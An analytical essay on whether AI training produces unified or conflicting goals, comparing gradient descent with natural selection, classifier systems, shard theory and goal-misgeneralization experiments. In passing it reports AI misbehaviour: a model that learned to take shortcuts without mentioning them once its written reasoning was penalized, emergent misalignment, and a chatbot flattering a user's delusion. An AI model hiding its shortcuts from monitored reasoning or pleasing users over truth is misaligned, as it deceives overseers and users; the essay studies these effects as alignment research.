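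*Fruit of Preterition* also argues that the remaining conflict is useful. Selection needs variation to work on, and slightly harmful variants supply it. Introns, the stretches that cells cut out when they copy genes for use, probably descend from parasitic DNA that carried its own cutting machinery. Cells later adapted some of that machinery. Elmore gives a similar example from the vertebrate immune system, which makes antibodies with machinery taken from jumping genes, pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.

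On this basis, the essay describes incoherence as an evolved commitment to exploring new designs. The examples support only the weaker claim that conflict sometimes later proved useful. The noise floor alone can explain why it survived until then. The essay addresses the objection that such a theory could explain any harmful trait as secretly beneficial, and claims only that these effects can exist in principle.

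### What a lower floor would change

If conflicts survive because they are too small for selection to remove, an optimizer with a lower noise floor should leave fewer of them. Suppose an organism could have 1,000 conflicts, each reducing its fitness by a fraction between 0.00000001 and 0.01, with the fractions spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A noise floor of 0.00005, the value for an effective population of 10,000, would leave about 620 of the conflicts, and a floor a hundred times lower would leave about 280.

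The combined harm to performance from the remaining conflicts would fall much further, by a factor of about 100, because the lower floor removes the most harmful ones first. A system could therefore perform almost as well in training as one with no conflict and still contain hundreds of small disagreements. If a new situation made some of them more harmful, the system's good training score would not have revealed that risk. The spread of harm in this example is arbitrary, but many other spreads would also produce this difference between the number of conflicts and their total harm.

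Pretraining can correct even rare conflicts between rules. In a run of 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's, a conflict that arises once in a million tokens arises 33 million times. Parameters that only the conflicting rules use have a gradient of zero on every other token, so those tokens add no noise to their corrections. Natural selection can't exclude noise in this way, because it acts only on an animal's total number of offspring. However, parameters that the rules share with the rest of the network do pick up noise from other tokens. The average correction for such a rare conflict is also tiny, so the run may end before the correction has had much effect.

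Outcome-reward training has a much higher floor than natural selection. Suppose two rules clash in half of all attempts, and the model succeeds about half the time. In the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, chance alone would typically make the success rates with and without the clash differ by about 0.04 percentage points, or nearly 0.1% of the success rate. Noise would hide a clash that lowered the success rate by less than this. Natural selection with an effective population of 10,000 has a floor of 0.005% of fitness, because it adds up results over roughly 10,000 generations of 10,000 animals, or 100 million lives.

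The comparison is rough, because earlier attempts become less relevant as the model changes during training. Still, it suggests that less conflict is a much safer prediction for pretraining than for outcome-reward training. A clash that often makes the model fail, like the coding assistant's, would be far above either floor.

A high floor may even favour a shared mechanism. Many biological networks are shaped like a bow tie, with many inputs feeding a small core and many outputs leaving it. The core reactions by which cells release energy from food are an example. *Fruit of Preterition* proposes that a pathway too weak for selection to act on gains influence by connecting to the core, but then controls its own effects less precisely. Selection then improves the whole arrangement and makes it harder to undo. Under gradient descent, each pathway would get its own correction without joining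 a core, so this pressure towards unity would be weaker.

The proposal is untested. The essay also suggests that such cores evolved to be fragile so that harmful mutants would die out quickly, but gives this idea only about a 30% chance of being true. It argues that coherence doesn't always rise with optimization pressure, because selection favours coherence only when it doesn't require giving up something more valuable.

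### Concepts that a genome cannot hold

Training an AI system resembles dog breeding, and differs from natural selection, in that people can select directly for what they want. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce, and a developer chooses the training data and the rewards. Breeders have made dogs far tamer than wolves, but they have to wait for useful mutations. Those mutations change behaviour only by changing how a body and brain develop, and a dog's genome has no room for a concept like "what people want from a companion".

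The human genome contains no concept of reproductive fitness. When hunger, fear and sexual desire conflict, no inherited mechanism works out which choice would leave more descendants. A language model, by contrast, can define fitness in detail, because pretraining has adjusted billions of parameters to fit text that explains it. It can also describe its developers' intentions.

This is mainly a reason for optimism about alignment, since developers could train a model to act on a concept that matches what they want. It also matters for coherence. If a coding assistant chose its actions based on what the user needs, it could use that one concept to decide between finishing quickly and testing a payment system. The concept would also apply to conflicts that never came up in training, which neither of the assistant's two rules could settle.

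But a model can have a concept without being motivated by it. A pretrained model has concepts of many different goals and can imitate characters who pursue them, without adopting any of those goals itself. Later training can connect a concept to behaviour, but the connection may be incomplete. A chatbot that recognizes a user's delusion may gently question it, because some of its training encouraged that, or agree with it, because other training rewarded pleasing the user. More precise credit would not resolve this conflict, because the rewards themselves conflict.

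Developers can respond to such problems much faster than breeders. If an AI system shows harmful but not catastrophic behaviour, its developers can add many examples of the situation to the next round of training. Breeders with the same problem might wait dozens of generations for a suitable mutation to arise and spread. The mutation would also be more likely than the added training to have harmful side effects, because it would act through the structure of the brain. If the breeders were also selecting for intelligence, they would often have to choose between the two improvements.

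Faster feedback does not by itself make a crude process precise. If a reward measures the wrong thing, applying it more often moves the system towards the wrong thing sooner, and adding data after each failure may leave the cause in place. The best reply is that speed helps when developers can also change the data and the reward. They might then keep up with new problems that appear too fast for evolution to correct. This doesn't show that developers will find every problem or that they can instil a particular value exactly.

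For coherence, the same ability makes premise 3 more plausible. Developers who suspect that two rules conflict can write tasks that activate both, so that training penalizes the conflict. For example, they could add urgent payment systems to the coding assistant's tasks. Natural selection could act on a clash between two drives only if animals happened to meet situations that triggered both. But this advantage comes from the developers' choice of tasks, and gradient descent contributes by correcting the parameters responsible for the resulting failures.

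Yudkowsky and Soares draw a less hopeful conclusion from the difference in capacity between genomes and networks. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that looking honest and friendly helped human ancestors long before those ancestors were clever enough to judge when lying was safe. A small genome could not encode a complete guide to lying, so selection sometimes produced people who really cared about honesty, which was simpler. Gradient descent could instead store many conversational patterns that each look honest where they apply. They are writing about whether AI systems will share human values, but the point also counts against this argument for unity, because a network large enough to hold an explicit concept of honesty is also large enough to store many separate patterns instead.

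## The argument that finer credit only improves the fit to training

Two separate patterns can contradict each other without hurting performance in training if they are never active at the same time there. This weakens premise 3, that conflict between goals hurts performance in training. It also weakens premise 4, that unity gained in training persists outside it, because a new situation may activate both patterns at once.

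### Conflicts count only as often as they occur

The training loss is an average over situations. If p(s) is the share of training examples that belong to situation s, and ℓ(s) is the network's average loss in that situation, then

L = Σ p(s) · ℓ(s)

The gradient is the same weighted sum, with the slope of each ℓ(s) in place of ℓ(s) itself.

The coding assistant's two rules conflict when an urgent task involves a payment system. Suppose a single parameter, v, determines how the assistant handles these tasks and affects nothing else. The assistant half-tests the program at v = 0 and weighs time against risk correctly at v = 1. Its loss on these tasks is ½(1 − v)². If they make up a share c of all tasks, the gradient for v is −c(1 − v). With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fraction 0.1 × c of the remaining conflict, 1 − v.

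| Share of tasks in which the rules collide | Conflict removed after 10,400 updates | Conflict removed after 350,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 65% | Practically all |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The shorter run is as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outcome-reward training, and the longer one is about as long as the pretraining of DeepSeek's largest model. Collisions as rare as one in a million arise easily, because two rules that each apply to one task in a thousand, independently of each other, both apply to one task in a million. Developers can write extra tasks for the collisions they foresee, but 1,000 such rules form about 500,000 pairs.

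The table assumes that every update uses the exact gradient over all tasks, so more precise credit assignment could not improve these figures. Real outcome-reward training would do worse with the one-in-a-million collision, because only about five of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would include it. A different optimizer, such as Adam, could do better. Adam takes relatively larger steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been small, which can make up for much of the rarity, although this rescaling has no effect on a gradient of zero.

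If the collision never occurs in training, updates from other tasks can still change how the assistant would handle it, because real rules share parameters with the rest of the network. For example, training on urgent medical software might teach the assistant to test thoroughly whenever mistakes are dangerous. These side effects can also be harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. No update is based on the assistant's mistakes in the collision itself, so its behaviour there depends on how the network generalizes.

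### What reward strengthens

Frequency weighting explains how contradictory rules can survive training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, suggests how such rules form. Turner treats reward as a signal that changes an agent, and argues that the agent need not end up wanting reward. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the brain credits the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun, and those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, training strengthens its habits of spotting trash and picking it up. Thoughts about the reward get no credit because they played no part in earning it.

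Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which describes an agent's values as a collection of contextual rules, or shards. Each shard grows stronger in the kinds of situation where it has led to reward. On this view, the coding assistant's rule about deadlines and its rule about payment systems are two shards with separate histories.

The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients in November 2022. A policy gradient makes a rewarded action more probable in any way available, which can mean strengthening a computation that favoured the action, weakening one that opposed it, or connecting one that previously had no influence on it. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Either contextual rules or a single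 mechanism that chose the same actions would fit this description.

The conclusion also depends on the algorithm. Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and their exchange prompted the post *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner accepts this for an idealized algorithm that works out the value of every state. An agent using it would cross the world to take drugs if they brought enough reward, but real agents can't explore that thoroughly. The essay leaves open how pretraining changes the argument. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen decisions aimed at getting reward. Reward might then become a goal shared across tasks.

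Turner also argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, training that selects for reaching the goal selects equally for reaching red objects. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested a similar effect on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then measured how strongly wrong suggestions changed the model's answers to 512 test questions.

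After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the training suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, wrong ones had almost no effect. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sum gains from following suggestions only if they are right more often than that. At 50%, the rule of following suggestions survived training even though it failed on half of the questions. This is probably because a model this small seldom got the sums right by itself, so training had little correct arithmetic to strengthen. A larger model or a longer run might have replaced the rule.

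Soubki and colleagues account for such changes with the Price equation, which Frank had applied to learning algorithms in general. The change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between how much of the trait each answer shows and how much the update multiplies that answer's probability. The equation fitted the results closely, but it breaks down past changes and doesn't forecast new ones. It implies that selection cannot act on a trait that none of the model's answers shows. Outcome rewards can therefore strengthen a unified way of weighing time against risk only if the coding assistant already uses it sometimes, or if other updates happen to produce it.

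The researchers found the same pattern inside a larger model during training on arithmetic word problems. Features more active in correct answers generally became stronger, and those more active in wrong answers became weaker, although the reward depended only on the answers. Most of this change happened in the first five updates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It notes that the discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

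Precise updates also cannot correct behaviour that the training signal does not detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

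### Goals that training leaves undetermined

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. They also found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels prevented the problem.

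*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such informative levels are rarer. Suppose a mouse scores between 0 and 1 in each maze, the intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the cheese lies away from the top-left corner in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Training that stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible may therefore produce this mouse. After training, it could fail in every maze where the cheese is away from the corner. The paper's theorem generalizes this example, proving that the wrong goal is possible under these conditions but not that training will produce it.

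The experiments used three tasks and varied the share of informative levels from 0% to 10%, with further runs at 100%. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training taught the intended goal.

| Task | Intended goal | Goal that also works in most training levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
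| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agents collected more keys than they needed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried methods that look for levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the maximum possible, and train on those levels more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods train it on more of those mazes. With the most advanced version, agents learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000. They learned it even with a share of zero when the method could edit levels to create informative ones.

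All of these methods updated the network with the same algorithm, PPO, so the improvement came from the choice of training situations and not from any change in how finely training assigned credit. The most advanced version was given the best possible score in each level. Methods that had to estimate this score still beat ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner, where a share of 1% was enough, but one of them did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The reward also has to be reliable in the rare levels, which may not be true outside a simulation.

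Goal misgeneralization is strong evidence that training can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, but it is weaker evidence of incoherence. A mouse that heads for the corner in every maze has one consistent goal, and in that respect it supports premise 4. The researchers also tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Some agents reached it in only some of those positions, which might mean that they pursued the cheese in some situations and the corner in others. But a mouse on its way to the corner also picks up any cheese in its path, so scores alone aren't enough to tell whether an agent switched goals or always headed for the corner.

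A result from language models looks more like a conflict between rules. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent moved around a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. But keys also systematically influenced its behaviour in grids where they had no use. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task instructions did not always suppress this association. If so, a contextual rule from training competed with the goal in the prompt.

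### Whether simplicity favours one general rule

Defenders of the argument for unity can reply that training could favor one general mechanism even when separate rules would score equally well, because a network has limited capacity and a general mechanism may take up less of it. Suppose each of the warehouse robot's aisle rules needs 50 parameters and a route planner needs 5,000. With more than 100 aisles, the planner is smaller than the rules combined. It can also find a way around a blocked aisle, so the unity gained in training would persist outside training.

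John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher whom Vendrov quotes in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), goes further and argues that a search process with a simple objective is so much more compact than many situation-specific computations that we can probably rule those out. His argument directly challenges shard theory.

Vendrov objects that a program with a short description can still take a lot of computation to run. Bogosort, for instance, is a very short program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until the items happen to be in order, which takes an average of about 3.6 million shuffles for ten items. When developers choose a network's design, they set how much computation and memory it can use in each pass. Gradient descent then optimizes the parameters to give the best output within those limits. If the robot's planner compares 1,000 routes, it uses most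 of its computation on routes it will reject, whereas learned rules could use all of the available computation to improve a single choice. Vendrov therefore thinks gradient descent may well produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, adds that search may not even have a short description inside a network. A programmer can write a loop once and have the computer repeat it, but a transformer, the standard design for language models, uses each weight at only one stage of a pass, so every round of a search needs its own weights. But the essay acknowledges that simplified one-layer transformers, trained on particular kinds of problem, learned to carry out a variant of gradient descent, which is itself a search method.

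These objections are weaker for models that reason in writing. Such a model runs the whole network again for each new token, using the same weights, so it can repeat a step many times and compare several plans before it acts. Its total computation grows with the length of its reasoning. Wentworth also replied to Vendrov that general search need not examine many candidates, since people solve hard problems mostly by finding subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agreed that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities but would hardly call that search, so they disagree partly about what "search" means.

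Another reply to Vendrov was that simple behaviours correspond to more of a network's possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov answered that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (a measure of size), and these need not have short descriptions. In the two-weight network, for example, weight decay favours two weights of about 1.41 over the pair 1 and 2, although "1 and 2" is shorter to write down.

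Limited capacity creates more pressure to compress during pretraining than during reinforcement learning. At 3 bits per token, the 33 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek's largest model carry about 100 trillion bits. Its 1.6 trillion parameters could hold only about 26 trillion bits, even at 16 bits each. The network cannot memorize all of its training text, so it has to find general patterns or leave out rare details. The outcome rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits. A large network has room to store that much as separate rules, so limited capacity gives little reason to expect this kind of training to merge them.

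Varied training can matter even when a model has ample capacity. Vendrov accepts that search may outperform shortcuts in randomized mazes, which have few regularities for shortcuts to exploit. Turner notes that broad training could strengthen reward-seeking through many tasks, while each specialized habit gets credit only from its own task, but adds that training selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

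Reinforcement learning may also remove specialized strategies directly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations in which a correct strategy becomes less common if its advantage is below average. Suppose a model uses a general method and a specialized one equally often on the same problems, and the general method succeeds 80% of the time while the specialized one succeeds 50% of the time. With the average reward of 0.65 as the baseline, the specialized method gets an average credit of −0.15, so it becomes rarer even though it often works. This is evidence that training can favour generality, but the paper studies problem-solving methods, and conflicting goals may behave differently. If the specialized method does better on some recognizable kind of problem, training can teach the model to keep both methods and switch between them.

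The case for one general rule is therefore strongest when training situations are too varied to handle separately, shortcuts fail in most of them, and the network has enough computation to run the general method. Even then, simplicity may favour an unintended goal. Heading for the top-left corner is simpler than looking for cheese, because the mouse doesn't need to recognize cheese. It could pursue this goal in every new maze and remain perfectly unified, but miss the cheese whenever it was elsewhere.

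## The argument that whole-life feedback unifies better

Giving each part of a network its own feedback can leave it with many separate rules. Feedback on the whole system might avoid this, because no part could then do well unless the whole did. If so, natural selection, which depends on how the whole organism does over its whole life, should produce more unified systems than gradient descent does. Computer scientists faced a similar choice in the 1970s and 1980s over whether a learning program should score single if-then rules or complete sets of them.

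### Rules that paid one another

In Holland's classifier systems, each rule had a number called its strength, which served as both a record of its success and a stock of money. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes how the standard version moved this money around:

1. The program finds every rule whose condition matches the current situation or a message from another rule.
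2. It computes a bid for each of these rules. Stronger rules and rules with more specific conditions bid more.
3. It picks winners at random, with better odds for higher bids, and carries out their instructions.
4. It takes each winner's bid and pays it to the rules that won on the previous step.
5. If a reward arrives from outside, the rule that produced the last action receives it.

Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Over many runs, credit moves back from the reward to the early rules that made it possible. A genetic algorithm periodically breeds new rules from the strong ones and discards weak ones.

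*Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) shows how this can go wrong. In a board game with two starting positions, for example, a system's rules might lead from the first position to a final move that wins 1,000 points. From the second, one rule leads to a narrow win worth 300, while another leads to a position where the same final move loses and earns nothing.

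After 1,000 games, the rule for the final move had a strength of 531, because some games that used it were won and others were lost. The rule that set up the loss had a strength of 644, although every game that used it ended with no reward. It gained its strength from the final rule's bids, which were sustained by rewards in games from the other starting position. The rule leading to the narrow win had a strength of only 300, so the program chose the losing rule more often. When Grefenstette instead gave every rule a share of the reward at the end of each game, the losing rule's strength fell to 4. The average reward rose from 526 to 628, out of a possible 650.

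### Scoring whole sets of rules

The rival approach kept a population of complete rule sets, tested each set on a series of tasks, and bred new sets from the best. It gave no separate credit to individual rules, so a useless rule could still survive in a good set, but it could not prosper while the set did badly. Smith (1983), in *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search*, reported that a system of this kind learned poker betting about as well as an earlier program with substantial built-in knowledge of the game. This became known as the Pittsburgh approach, after the university where Smith and Kenneth De Jong worked, and Holland's became known as the Michigan approach (*Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems*, 2015).

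Grefenstette compared the two on a harder problem, in which a program took eight steps across a grid of 288 states and received a reward only at the end. The averages come from five runs of each method.

| How the program assigned credit | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 250 |
| To single rules, by bucket brigade | 468 |
| To single rules, by sharing the final reward | 632 |
| To whole rule sets | 724 |
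| To whole rule sets, with shared rewards guiding the choice of rule | 791 |
| To whole rule sets, with both kinds of rule strength | 943 |
| Best possible | 1,000 |

Scoring whole sets beat both ways of scoring single rules, which supports the case for coarse feedback. But the best system used all three methods. The program chose which sets would breed by how well each whole set performed. Within a set, each rule's share of past rewards helped the program choose between rules that matched the same situation. The program also used the bucket brigade's strengths to identify rules that tended to work in sequence, and placed them side by side so that offspring would inherit them together. Grefenstette cautions that the results of scoring single rules depend on settings that nobody had much experience in tuning.

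### Local credit without parasites

Other researchers kept separate credit for each part and changed how the program calculated it. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blame the failures of Holland's systems on the lack of property rights. Several rules could be active when a reward arrived, and they usually shared it, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action made the result worse.

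Their own program, Hayek, auctions the whole task to one small module at a time. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. Payments between modules never create or destroy money. If every trade a module makes is profitable, a new module can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside. Hayek learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed 8 at most. When Baum and Durdanovic drew the winner at random in proportion to the bids, as some classifier systems do, the program never solved problems with more than six blocks.

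Another solution was to score a rule by how accurately it predicted its reward. In the board game, the rule for the final move would predict about 500 points and receive either 1,000 or 0, so it would score badly. Two narrower rules, one for each position, would score well. Bull reports that a 1995 system built on this idea solved several well-known problems optimally. Here more accurate credit replaces one general rule with two contextual ones, as we would expect from the argument that finer credit only improves the fit. But the splitting has a limit. Holland's first system, which also rewarded accuracy, favoured the more general of two equally accurate rules.

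Backpropagation also gives each part its own credit, but without the flaw in Holland's method, as Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. A parameter that helped set up a lost game could not receive credit for games won without it.

This protection applies to a network's parameters, but not necessarily to the steps of a long task. Grefenstette notes that the bucket brigade is closely related to temporal-difference learning, which developers use to divide credit between steps. Suppose a value network can't distinguish the winning position from the losing one and gives both a value of 500. A move into the losing position then gets credit for reaching a position valued at 500, just as the losing rule did. More training can correct this only if the network's inputs show how the positions differ.

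### Whether learning to act makes agents short-sighted

An agent sees the results of only the actions it takes. Demski also conjectures that it needs a second part that learns to predict, such as a value network, and that this part supplies the feedback for choosing actions.

One part learns to predict accurately and the other to earn reward, so their objectives differ. The predictive part also needs protection from the part that acts. If rewards could change the forecasts directly, the forecasts could become more optimistic without becoming more accurate, and training would then credit the wrong actions. An agent built this way would be permanently divided, however precisely training adjusted each part.

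Demski also conjectures that any agent that learns through such a predictive part will be short-sighted, meaning it ignores some effects of its choices. In pretraining, for example, a language model gets credit for predicting the next word of an existing text, but none for making later words easier to predict. Similarly, an agent with a value network gets no advance credit for a consequence that the network fails to forecast. A short-sighted agent can still have coherent goals, because its choices may fit a single ranking of the outcomes it does take into account. The conjecture is therefore more about which outcomes an agent's goals cover than about whether those goals conflict.

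Demski doesn't give these conjectures a high probability, and current practice doesn't show whether they are true. GRPO trains agents without a value network, which seems to be evidence against the need for a predictive part. But those agents start as language models that have already learned to predict text. Their training also divides experience into separate attempts at repeatable tasks, which provides the recurring situations that such methods need.

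Natural selection is a partial exception, because it changes inherited behaviour directly according to reproductive success and needs no predictive part. Animals can't learn from this feedback during their own lives, since it works through their deaths, so if Demski is right, an animal that learns would still need a predictive part. Demski suspects that evolution is short-sighted too, and the t haplotype in mice is a plausible example. Selection favours this block of genes because it gains copies in the next generation, even if it harms the population later.

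### Shared fate in organisms

The genes in an animal resemble the rules in a Pittsburgh set because they mostly reproduce together or not at all. Lachmann et al. (2003) observe that units that share a fate also share interests. A gene's "interest" is shorthand for whatever would leave more copies of it.

Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, gives a simple model of how shared fate affects competition. Each member of a group spends some fraction of its resources on competing with the others. If one member spends x and the group's average is y, that member's fitness is

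w = (x / y) · (1 − y)

The first factor is the member's success against its neighbours, and the second is the success of the group, which falls as competition uses up resources. If r is the correlation between group members in how much they compete, selection settles on a level of competition equal to 1 − r. Competition uses up all the resources when r is 0, half when r is 0.5, and none when r is 1, because then no member can gain on neighbours that compete exactly as much as it does.

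Groups usually compete with each other less often than their members do. If s is the relative frequency of competition between groups, the level of competition inside them becomes

(1 − r) / (1 − r + r · s)

When r is 0.5 and s is 0.1, the share of resources that goes to competition rises from 50% to 91%. When r is 1, the share stays at zero for any s above zero. Infrequent feedback on the whole system is therefore enough to keep the parts from competing when they can't gain at one another's expense, but it is weak when they can.

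An animal's genes can compete, because only one of its two copies of a gene can enter each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance. *Social Justice, Genomic Justice and the Veil of Ignorance*, an essay by the philosopher Samir Okasha, compares this to a thought experiment by John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. In both cases, randomness prevents any party from favouring its own position. The essay describes fair meiosis as arguably a prerequisite for cohesive organisms to exist.

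This helps explain why biologists say that an animal's traits have a purpose. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* argues that treating something as an agent requires "unity of purpose". Organisms are the main biological examples, because their traits generally serve the single goal of raising the organism's fitness. *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (Patten, Schenkel and Ågren, 2023) calls it a paradox that organisms look so coherent when selfish genes and cancer cells can undermine them from within.

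Meiotic drivers are genes that bias meiosis or destroy the eggs or sperm that lack them. A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype typically passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of 50%. Females pass it to half of theirs, so the average over both sexes is about 70%. While the haplotype is rare, selection on whole mice can stop it from spreading only if carriers have at least 29% fewer offspring than other mice, since 70% of 71 is about the same as 50% of 100. A 29% disadvantage is thousands of times the noise floor for an effective population of 10,000, so selection would easily remove an ordinary mutation that harmful. But the t haplotype's success also depends on the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit it.

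Mitochondrial genes escape fair inheritance in another way. In most flowering plants, mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, pass to the next generation only through the egg. Some mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making pollen, which leaves more resources for seeds that carry those genes.

Genes in the same genome can have conflicting interests even when inheritance is fair. *The meaning of intragenomic conflict* (Gardner and Úbeda, 2017) defines this conflict as a disagreement between genes' inclusive-fitness interests, which include effects on copies in relatives. For example, a mother's later offspring may have a different father, so a gene that a fetus inherited from its father gains less from leaving food for them than a gene from its mother does.

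Shared fate explains well why bodies work as units, but it explains less about goals. Human genes mostly have a shared fate, yet people in the phone survey by Wenzel and colleagues reported a recent conflict in a third of their answers. A fear of heights can serve reproduction, as a heart or a liver does, and still conflict with a wish to see the view. Whole-life feedback on genes with a shared fate has not been enough to make human goals coherent.

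### Whether parameters can conflict as genes do

The biological theory applies to things that make copies of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes replicators, which are things that are copied, from interactors, which interact with the environment as cohesive wholes and so determine which replicators spread. Usually, genes are the replicators and animals are the interactors.

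A network's parameters are not replicators in this sense. Each has a fixed place in the network, and an update changes its value without copying it or moving it into a neighbour's place, so no parameter can do what the t haplotype does. Ordinary training also gives the parameters a shared fate from the start, because they all share one loss, while genes needed fair meiosis to come close to a shared fate. Some biologists dislike the language of conflict even for organisms. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, a collection edited by Ågren and Patten, mentions a contributor who regards "conflict" between an organism's levels as a metaphor.

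This weakens the biological case for coarse feedback. Genes cooperate because they succeed together, and a network's parameters succeed together too, although gradient descent also measures the effect of each one. Coalitional Darwinism explains how separate replicators come to reproduce as a unit, a problem that a single network does not have. Contextual rules inside the network can still conflict, but this happens because training never penalized the conflict enough, not because one rule gains copies from it.

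The problem can return when agents are scored separately. Developers now train teams of agents, each with its own parameters and sometimes its own reward. A common reward would give the agents a shared fate, but may not be enough to make them cooperate. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earned a small reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if both doors were opened. The first agent to use the key therefore had to drop it for the other, which could not see that the first had done so.

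An agent gained nothing by keeping the key after using it, so the agents' interests did not conflict. Even so, all nine algorithms tested earned the joint reward less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their doors were open and whether they held the key did not help. Simple policy-gradient agents did much better than chance once their input included their own previous action, although their results varied widely between runs. When parts share a fate, none gains by working against the others, but each must still learn which of its actions helped. Within a single network, backpropagation can supply that information.

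### A whole life as a single test

Another argument for whole-life feedback, which doesn't depend on conflict between genes, is that evolution selects more strongly than gradient descent for mechanisms that help everywhere, such as general intelligence. An inherited change to the brain lasts an animal's whole life. A cortical neuron that fires about once every six or seven seconds fires some 240 million times in 50 years, and selection acts on the combined result. A network update instead starts from the changes that would have improved the output on single examples, so on this argument gradient descent can accumulate many small fixes.

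One reply is that training averages these changes over a batch, which can contain millions of tokens, so a change that helped on one token but harmed the output on many others would be averaged out. Optimizers such as Adam also average over recent batches. In pretraining, scoring each token separately also gives the same total loss as scoring the whole text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to 4.6. The probability of the whole text is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and its loss is also 4.6. The two losses are the same function of the parameters, so they have the same gradient, and scoring each token separately cannot favour narrower rules.

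A lifetime score also doesn't require every change to be general. A mutation that helps a lot in one situation can raise fitness as much as one that helps a little in many. Selection has produced single-purpose reflexes such as blinking, and many mutations have fairly limited effects even though the animal carries them all its life. Selection can also favor a mutation that does harm in winter if it does more good in summer, just as a batch update can improve one example at the expense of another. If one example pushes a parameter up by 4 and another pushes it down by 3, the average still pushes it up by 0.5. Gradient agreement filtering, a recent technique, is stricter than either process because it leaves out gradients that disagree too much with one another.

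The lifetime argument is stronger when it includes the noise floor. Suppose an inherited rule gives an animal 10% more offspring, but only one animal in 10,000 ever meets the situation where it applies. The average advantage is 0.00001, which is below the floor of 0.00005 for an effective population of 10,000, so selection could hardly favour it. A general mechanism that handled 1,000 such situations equally well would have an advantage of 0.01, which is 200 times the floor. Pretraining could strengthen both the general mechanism and many of the narrow rules. Coarse feedback would then lead to more general mechanisms because it barely rewards most narrow improvements. But it would also barely penalise most narrow conflicts, so existing rules could go on contradicting each other.

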